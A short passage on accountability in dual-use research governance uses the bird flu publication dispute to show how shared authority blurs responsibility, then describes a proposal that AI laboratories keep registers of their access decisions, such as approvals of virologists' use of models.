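A single authoriser is easier to blame, since nobody else made the decision. Responsibility can be less clear when several bodies are involved, as in the bird flu dispute. If someone had misused Fouchier's paper, the American board could have said that it only gave advice, *Science* that it had followed that advice, and the Dutch government that it had only granted an export licence.

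Mistakes are easier to trace when each body has a separate role than when they share a vote, as long as each records what it decided and why. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that AI laboratories publish a register of their decisions. A confidential version could cover individual approvals. If an approved virologist later misused a model, investigators could check whether the reviewers had missed a warning in the application or the developer had ignored one in the virologist's conversations with the model.
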